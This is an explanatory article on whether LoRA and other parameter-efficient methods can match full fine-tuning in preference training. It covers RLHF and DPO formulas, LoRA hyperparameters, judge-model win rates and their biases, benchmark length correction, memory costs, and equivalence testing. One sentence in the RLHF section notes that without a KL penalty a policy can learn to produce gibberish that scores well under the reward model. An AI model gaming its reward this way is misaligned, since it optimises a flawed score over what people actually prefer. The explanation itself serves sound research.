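# Parameter-efficient alignment: how much of a language model must be trained to match full preference training

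## Preference training and the scores used to compare models

Preference training adjusts a language model toward responses that people like better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Even a mid-sized model has several billion of them. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and train the model on those pairs. The standard method, full fine-tuning, lets every weight change. This takes a lot of memory because the hardware has to hold each weight, its gradient, and the optimizer's running records for it.

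Parameter-efficient training uses fewer computing resources than full training because it freezes nearly all the weights and trains only a small part. The question is whether raters like a 7-billion-parameter model's responses as much when only a few million parameters are trained as when all of them are.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, reported an early result suggesting that training a small fraction of a model's parameters may be enough. They trained 16.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total, in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices. Their model won 47.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, while a publicly released, fully fine-tuned version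 of LLaMA-7B won 46.7%. The difference is well within the sampling error for the 805 prompts, and Sun and colleagues did not train the second model themselves because they lacked the hardware. A pool of language models, including GPT-4, picked the winners, with no human judges. Interpreting such a result requires some knowledge of how the models were trained and more of how they were scored.

### From demonstrations to preferences

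*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of the usual training sequence, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to reproduce example responses that about 40 contractors had written for some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs (four responses make six pairs, nine make 36). Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which roughly limits how well any model can predict a single contractor's choice.

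From here there are two routes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by training a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Its loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

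Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other response, and $D$ the set of preference pairs. The score $r_\phi(x,y)$ comes from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the first response's score minus the second's. Differences of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%.

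The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Raw scores from separately trained reward models are therefore not comparable. The models can be compared by accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues found an accuracy of 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been used in training and 69.6% for contractors whose choices had not. The reward model predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would.

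The last step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to write responses that score highly. The objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times a divergence:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.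 Sun and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$. If training has made a response $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as probable as before, the penalty is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$, which reduces a reward of 2 to 1.8.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses much like the SFT model's own. Its scores are unreliable for very different responses, so without the penalty the policy can learn to produce gibberish that scores well. The scale of $\beta$ varies between papers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study that compares full and LoRA training, multiplies the reward by $1-\beta$ and the divergence by $\beta$. Only the ratio of these two weights affects the optimum, so the paper's $\beta$ of 0.5 corresponds to 1 in the formula above.

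This step also needs the most memory, because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), holds four models at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

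$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

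$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

No explicit KL penalty appears. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model.

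Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −50 under the reference model to −48, while lowering that of the rejected response from −45 to −48. The margin is $2 - (-3) = 5$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.622$, or 0.474. Before training, the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to one minus the $\sigma$ value, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 here, so pairs that the model already orders correctly contribute less and less to training.

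The DPO loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the preferred response had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6, the loss would still be 0.474. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the preferred response.

### What a trainable fraction counts

These formulas don't specify which parameters training may change. In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model may change. An adapter is any small trained component added to a frozen model. When only an adapter is trained, $\theta$ contains just the adapter's parameters, and the loss stays the same. The trainable fraction is the number of parameters that training may change divided by the number of parameters in the whole model.

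A LoRA adapter of the size that Sun and colleagues describe, on four matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, has about 8.4 million parameters. Their figure of 16.7 million presumably covers two adapters, one on the policy and one on the value model. The value model is not used after training, so if that is right, the released model's new behavior comes from an adapter with about 0.12% as many parameters as the model.

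The trainable fraction also isn't the same as the share of weights that end up different, and neither figure determines how much a developer must store for each version of the model. The table lists all three for LLaMA-7B, which has about 6.7 billion parameters, with the 8.4-million-parameter adapter.

| Method | Parameters trained | Original weights that end up different | Parameters stored per version |
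|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | up to 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 8.4 million | none | 8.4 million |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the model | 8.4 million | up to 2.1 billion | 6.7 billion |

The last row is surprising because a trainable fraction of 0.12% can go with a changed fraction of about 32%. Sidahmed and colleagues add their trained adapters to the weights once, after which the model runs like any other. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, which is a full-sized matrix that generally has no zeros, so adding it slightly changes every weight it is added to. Conversely, full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but some may stay the same, for instance where the update is too small to register in the number format.

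At two bytes per parameter, a fully tuned version takes about 13.5 gigabytes of storage, while the separate adapter takes about 17 megabytes. The difference matters mainly to someone who keeps a version for each customer. None of the three counts measures how far the model's behavior has moved, and KL divergence is a closer measure of that.

### Win rates and who decides them

The most common score in these comparisons is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a competitor's. The score depends on how ties are counted. The adjusted win rate counts a tie as half a win, so two equal models score 50%. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the plain win rate is 40%, the adjusted win rate is 55%, and the win rate excluding ties is 57%. Readers can therefore misread a score by a wide margin if the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties.

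A win rate also depends on the opponent, which is often a third model. Both LLaMA figures, 47.5% and 46.7%, are win rates against text-davinci-003. The two LLaMA models were never compared directly, and two models can beat a third equally often while doing well on quite different prompts.

Most "human-preference scores" in the literature on small updates come not from people but from judge models, which are language models that pick the better of two responses. Ouyang and colleagues are an exception, since their main measure was contractors' choices. Sidahmed and colleagues used a larger Google model, PaLM 2 L, as the judge and checked it against people on 50 samples. Judge models are now used beyond evaluation, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes them as a practical paradigm for preference-based alignment too.

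The main evidence for trusting language models as judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters and found that GPT-4 agreed with a rater on 85% of the pairs where both picked a winner, while two raters agreed on 81%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. This agreement is respectable, but it is an average over models of very unequal strength. When both picked a winner, GPT-4 and the raters agreed about 70% of the time for models close in strength and nearly 100% for models far apart. An adapter-trained model and its fully tuned counterpart are about as close as two models get, so the relevant figure is 70%, compared with 50% by chance.

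The judge's biases also show more when the two answers are similar. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers from the same model, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, mostly because it favored whichever came first. The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice with the order swapped and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Sidahmed and colleagues did for summaries. Judges also have trouble with harder questions. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges themselves, four of the five scores reported for GPT-4o with a widely used judging prompt were in the fifties, out of 100.

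The wording of the judge's instructions can change a result by more than the differences discussed here. Rafailov and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare an SFT model's summaries with those of a PPO-trained one. People preferred the SFT summaries 43% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 27% of the time when instructed to judge which summary was better, and 32% when also instructed to judge which was more concise.

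### What the common benchmarks ask

Comparisons of full and partial training often use MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues), AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard, which comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length correction used in AlpacaEval 2.

| Benchmark | Prompts | The judge's task | Score |
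|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions typical of users of a chatbot demo | Give the probability that the response beats GPT-4 Turbo's | Average probability, as a win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult, mostly technical user prompts | Write an answer of its own, then rate the response against a GPT-4 model's on a five-point scale, in both orders | Win rate against the GPT-4 model |
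| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories | Grade each response out of 10, with no opponent | Average over 160 turns |

The length correction answers a real defect. Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for concise answers and then for detailed ones, and its raw AlpacaEval win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's choice on each instruction $x$:

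$$P(\text{win on }x)=\sigma\!\left(a+b\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+c\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The term $a$ is the quality gap between the model and its opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $b$ and $c$ are fitted weights. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the opponent's. With the correction, the same change of instructions moves the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction adjusts only for length, so the judge may still favor other features for poor reasons, such as bulleted lists.

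Dubois and colleagues also report that length-controlled scores rank models almost exactly as human visitors do on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation is 0.98, up from 0.94 without length control. However, the 38 models compared range from weak to very strong, and a benchmark can rank such a wide range well yet fail to distinguish models of similar strength. Li and colleagues tested this by counting the pairs among 20 leading models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. These made up 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Because MT-Bench does not separate most pairs of strong models, equal scores on it are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

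The benchmarks can also give conflicting results for the same pair of models. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with DPO twice, once in full and once through a single added layer. The full and one-layer versions scored nearly the same on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (25.20% and 25.74%), Arena-Hard (45.5% and 45.1%) and the first turn of MT-Bench (8.21 for both). The one-layer version led by five points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate (25.83% against 20.92%), probably because its responses were longer, since the lead nearly disappears under length control. But it scored lower on MT-Bench's follow-up questions, with 6.70 against 7.80 for the full version. The judge throughout was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model of the same family, rather than the GPT-4 judges these benchmarks are known for, so the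 scores can be compared with each other but not with a published leaderboard.

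## Setting up a low-rank adapter

An adapter may score below full fine-tuning because it has too few parameters or because it was trained with poor settings. The two causes look the same in a table of win rates. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how LoRA works and what its main settings do: which matrices get an adapter, the rank, a scaling constant called $\alpha$, the learning rate and the batch size.

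### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two thin matrices that training changes. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is a whole number much smaller than both $d$ and $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant the experimenter picks before training.

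The attention matrices in LLaMA-7B are 4,096 by 4,096. At rank 8, $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to eight, and $B$ expands them back into 4,096, which are scaled and added to the output of $W$. The adapter can therefore respond to only eight features of the input and change the output only along combinations of eight directions. It has $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

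Hu and colleagues started $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model begins training identical to the reference model. Both matrices can't start at zero. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G.$$

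Because $B$ starts at zero, the first training step changes only $B$, and $A$ starts to change at the second. If $A$ also started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn.

After training, a developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing $W'$ once, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Earlier adapters lacked this advantage because they were extra layers that the model had to run in sequence. Hu and colleagues found that two such designs slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% and 30% when it processed one short input at a time. A developer can also leave the adapter unmerged, so that one server can hold many adapters and a single copy of the base model.

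### Counting the parameters

LLaMA-7B consists mostly of 32 layers with the same structure. Each has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The attention part has four matrices, known as the query, key, value and output projections. With a rank-8 adapter on all four, the number of trained parameters is

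$$32 \times 4 \times 65{,}536 = 8{,}388{,}608,$$

or about 0.12% of the model's 6.74 billion. Many experimenters adapt only the query and value projections, which halves the count to 4.19 million (0.06%), and this is the figure often quoted for LLaMA-7B. The feed-forward part has three matrices per layer, each 4,096 by 11,008 or the reverse. Adapters on those as well would add 11.6 million parameters and bring the total to 20.0 million (0.30%). "LoRA with rank 8" can thus mean anything from 4.2 to 20.0 million trained parameters in the same model, and a paper has to name the matrices for its trainable fraction to make sense.

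### Which matrices, and what rank

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters, and left the feed-forward layers to future work. Many later experimenters copied this choice, which now looks like a poor one, at least outside preference training.

The main evidence comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using the best learning rate found for each condition. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention matrices alone (rank 256, 0.25 billion parameters) did clearly worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward matrices alone (rank 128, 0.24 billion parameters). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further gain. The researchers saw the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model, where each word passes through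 only some of the feed-forward blocks, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports a similar result for programming, where most of the benefit of adapting every matrix came from the feed-forward ones.

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation. In a short training run, a step on one example changes the prediction for another by an amount that depends on the dot product of their gradients. This dot product is a sum over all trainable parameters, so the layers with the most parameters usually dominate it. In LLaMA-7B, the feed-forward layers hold about 64% of the parameters. An adapter that skips them leaves out most of the sum, so its training departs from full fine-tuning from the start.

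The rank sets how much an adapter can represent. If $r$ were as large as the rank of $W$, the adapter could produce any change that full fine-tuning could. The rank needed depends on the task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) varied the rank on two Qwen3 models with 5,000 supervised examples each. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 raised the loss on held-out data by 0.006 to 0.010 nats and rank 32 by at most 0.003. Rank 128 lowered it by less than 0.001. (A loss that is 0.01 nats higher means the model gives each correct token about 1% less probability on average.) These differences are probably too small for a judge model to detect. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* recommends rank 256 because ranks of 16 to 64 were often too low for programming, while Thinking Machines Lab found rank 1 sufficient for reinforcement learning on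 mathematics.

### Alpha

The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the adapter's output, and it is easy to get wrong because software supplies a default. Sun and colleagues used rank 8 and $\alpha = 64$ in their PPO experiment on LLaMA-7B, a factor of 8. When they used their code library's default of $\alpha = 1$, a factor of 1/8, the win rate fell by about 6 points.

PPO with $\alpha = 64$ raised the win rate from the SFT model's 37.0% to 47.5%. The default setting trained the same number of parameters but reached only about 41.5%, less than half of that gain. This is some five points below the 46.7% of the fully tuned model. If Sun and colleagues had kept the default, readers could easily have concluded that training 0.2% of the parameters is not enough.

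The effect is so strong because Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the gradients but not Adam's steps, and it reduces how much each step changes the model. Thinking Machines Lab showed that for Adam, dividing $\alpha$ by 64 is equivalent to dividing the learning rate of $B$ by 64. The adapter with $\alpha = 1$ was probably undertrained rather than too small.

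Since $\alpha$ and the learning rate have similar effects, Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and never tuned it. But the two aren't fully interchangeable. Standard software applies one learning rate to both matrices, so raising it also makes $A$ train faster, which raising $\alpha$ doesn't do. This may be why *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that a higher learning rate could not make up for a low $\alpha$. At rank 256, $\alpha = 512$ beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate, and raising the learning rate instead made training unstable. The paper recommends setting $\alpha = 2r$.

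O'Neill and colleagues, however, found that $\alpha = 32$ ($r/2$) worked better than 16 or 64 at rank 64. They tested these values only at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, so their result supports using 32 with that learning rate more than it supports 32 as a general value. I would be wary of any universal rule for $\alpha$. It is safer to fix $\alpha$ at a sensible value and search over the learning rate.

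### Learning rate

The factor $1/r$ has a useful side effect, which is that the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. To see why, write the product as a sum over the columns $b_i$ of $B$ and the rows $a_i^{\top}$ of $A$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}.$$

All $r$ terms start out alike, with $a_i$ random and $b_i$ zero, so the first training step changes each by the same expected amount. The adapter is $\alpha$ times their average, so its expected first update is the same at every rank. Without the $1/r$, the adapter would be $\alpha$ times their sum, and the first update at rank 64 would be eight times as large as at rank 8. Thinking Machines Lab found the early learning curves for different ranks so close together that its researchers suspected a bug. The curves separate later, but the best learning rate still changed by less than a factor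 of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extended the argument beyond the first step. Once both matrices have moved, each term in the sum grows with the square of the learning rate $\eta$, so the size of the update is proportional to $r\eta^2$ times the factor in front of the sum. If that factor is $1/r$, the rank cancels. If it is a constant, $\eta$ has to fall as $1/\sqrt{r}$, so quadrupling the rank halves the best rate. Their experiments on Llama-3.2-1B agreed with this, but under the $1/r$ factor, training diverged at rates only slightly above the best one. They also found that if $B$ starts random, $A$ starts at zero and the factor is 1, the best learning rate for the adapter matches the best one for full fine-tuning. An experimenter could then find the rate with adapters, which take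 less compute to train, and reuse it for the full run.

With the usual setup, the best learning rate for LoRA is much higher than for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab searched over learning rates for 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. The multiplier seemed to be nearer 15 in very short runs. The company's *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its training service, warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

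O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio, 33. Across nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the best rate was about $10^{-3}$ for LoRA and $3\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. They tested rates roughly a factor of three apart, so ratios of 10 and 33 are only one step apart. They also lowered the rate gradually during training, whereas Thinking Machines Lab held it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate with LoRA, it did much worse than the decreasing rate at $10^{-3}$ and about equally well at $3\times10^{-4}$, so a constant schedule probably favors a lower rate.

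Even with well-chosen learning rates, full fine-tuning had a loss equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The adapters were also large, at 3.1% to 12.6% of the model's parameters.

Setting LoRA's learning rate to 10 times that of full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using rates chosen in advance: $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. Over 15 runs of each, full fine-tuning led by 84.6% to 82.6%. A later search showed that both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates. The original rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA's loss from poor tuning was therefore larger than the 2-point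 gap between the methods, which might otherwise have been attributed to LoRA's capacity. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning runs, however, LoRA tolerated a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

### Batch size

The batch size is the number of examples used in each training step. Thinking Machines Lab trained on 10,000 reasoning examples at several batch sizes and found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. The gap grew with the batch size, and a higher rank did not reduce it. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. The researchers suspect the cause is the product $BA$, which is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so experimenters who can choose the batch size may not have this problem.

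In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the choice of batch size alone could change accuracy by more than 10%. The best batch size depended on the amount of data but hardly at all on the rank or model size, so they suggest finding it with a small model and a low rank on the full dataset.

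Lee and Lee also used batch size to explain a contradiction between two variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest components of the original weight matrix and MiLoRA from the weakest, yet the creators of each reported gains over ordinary LoRA on the same benchmarks. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, matching the batch sizes their creators had used. When each method had its best settings, ordinary LoRA beat both variants on mathematics. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that a range of LoRA variants also reached similar peak scores when each had its own best learning rate. Differences in tuning could also make an adapter look better or worse than full fine-tuning.

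### Whether the advice applies to preference training

Thinking Machines Lab tested supervised fine-tuning, which it scored by loss, and verifiable-reward training on mathematics, in which a program checks the answer. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work with the company's software, adds another verifiable-reward result. On the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, a rank-1 adapter with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ matched the average training reward of full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ over 500 steps. None of these experiments used preference pairs or a reward model that can be wrong.

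Direct tests of $\alpha$ in preference training seem to be few and narrow. Sun and colleagues' PPO runs compared two values 64-fold apart. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) compared values of 12, 16 and 24, which span only a twofold range, for DPO on Qwen3-8B at rank 16. An $\alpha$ of 16 gave the best average score across eight interactive environments, 72.3%. These scores measure success at tasks such as games and web shopping, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people would prefer the responses.

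*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) searched learning rates between $5\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$ on 500 held-out examples and chose $10^{-4}$ for all its preference training. It did no matching search for full fine-tuning, so it can't confirm the factor of 10. Its adapters covered only the attention projections, at rank 16 with $\alpha = 32$. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), another DPO study, also used attention-only adapters with the same ratio of $\alpha$ to rank. Both studies thus follow the older convention of adapting only attention, and neither tested it against adapters on the feed-forward layers.

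When an attention-only adapter falls short of full fine-tuning, its location could be the cause, so the result is weak evidence of how many parameters preference training needs. A match is more reliable, because a better-placed adapter would probably have done at least as well. The same reasoning applies to batch size. Hugging Face advises fewer than 32 examples per step with LoRA, while Sun and colleagues used 128 for their PPO updates.

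### Memory and storage

Most of the memory in full fine-tuning goes to things other than the weights. A common setup with Adam uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites an equivalent rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion parameters. At that rate, the 6.74 billion parameters of LLaMA-7B require about 108 gigabytes.

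A frozen weight needs only the two bytes that store it. The table shows this calculation for adapters of different sizes. The storage column assumes two bytes per parameter and, for the adapters, one shared copy of the base model.

| Trainable fraction | Parameters trained | Memory for weights, gradients and Adam | Storage for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.74 billion | 107.8 GB | 13,500 GB |
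| 1% | 67.4 million | 14.6 GB | 148 GB |
| 0.12% | 8.4 million | 13.6 GB | 30 GB |
| 0.001% | 67,400 | 13.5 GB | 13.6 GB |

Training a 1% adapter instead of the full model saves 93 gigabytes of memory. Shrinking the adapter a thousandfold, to 0.001%, saves only about one gigabyte more, because the frozen model has to be in memory however small the adapter is. Hu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 show the same limit. LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the space GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up at two bytes each.

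The table leaves out the intermediate results kept in memory to compute gradients. Their size depends on the batch size and text length, and an adapter still needs many of them because its gradients have to pass back through the frozen layers. *Abstractive summarization from Audio Transcription* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA processing one example at a time uses 26 megabytes for the adapter's weights and 567 megabytes for the gradients of its inputs. PPO's other models take up additional memory.

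LoRA also saves at most about a third of the training computation, however low its rank. For each token, full fine-tuning of an $N \times N$ matrix takes about $3N^2$ multiplications: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. Thinking Machines Lab points out that LoRA avoids the last step and adds $6Nr$ multiplications at rank $r$. For a 4,096-wide matrix, LoRA therefore needs 67.1% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 66.7% at rank 1.

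To reduce training memory much further, a developer has to shrink the frozen model. *QLoRA* (2023) does this by storing the frozen weights in four bits each instead of 16 and training ordinary LoRA adapters on top. This cuts LLaMA-7B's weights from 13.5 gigabytes to about 3.4, which saves roughly nine times as much memory as cutting a 1% adapter to 0.001%. With this method, Dettmers and Pagnoni could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, and they report no loss of performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning.

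Very small adapters are useful mainly for saving storage when a developer keeps many versions of a model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 adapters of 35 megabytes each would take up 354 gigabytes. For LLaMA-7B, shrinking the adapter from 8.4 million parameters to 67,400 saves about 17 megabytes per version. That is trivial for a single model, but a company with a personal adapter for each of a million users would save about 17 terabytes.

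## Testing whether a small update has matched a full one

Sun and colleagues' adapter won 47.5% of its comparisons and the fully tuned model won 46.7%. An ordinary statistical test would find no significant difference between them, but a test on too few prompts can also miss a real difference. Showing that the models match requires a different kind of test and a comparison that favors neither training method.

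### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample of all the prompts it could have contained. A win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A win rate of 47% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the errors of two win rates are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for Sun and colleagues' 0.8-point difference therefore runs from −4.1 to +5.7. This is consistent with no difference, but also with the adapter being four points worse than full fine-tuning.

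With 805 prompts per model, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a true gap of 4 points about 64% of the time. The gap would have to be about 7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, or about 20 points with 100 prompts. Collecting less data therefore makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely when a true gap exists.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a match. The experimenter first states the largest gap that would not matter, known as the margin $\delta$. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the adapter is worse by at least $\delta$ and the other against the hypothesis that it is better by at least $\delta$. The models count as equivalent if the data reject both. This is the same as checking that the whole interval

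$$\hat d \pm 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$$

lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, where $\hat d$ is the observed difference. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that this is a 90% interval and not a 95% one because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate.

Sun and colleagues' result does not pass with a margin of 3 points, because the 90% interval runs from −3.3 to +4.9, past the margin at both ends. The result establishes neither a difference nor a match, so it is better described as "unresolved", the term *Hierarchical Alignment* uses for every interval that contains zero.

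Two models can also differ detectably and still be equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini on listeners' ratings of sound quality, using a five-point scale and an equivalence margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is probably real, but it falls within the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by that standard. The test would not have shown equivalence with a margin of 0.2.

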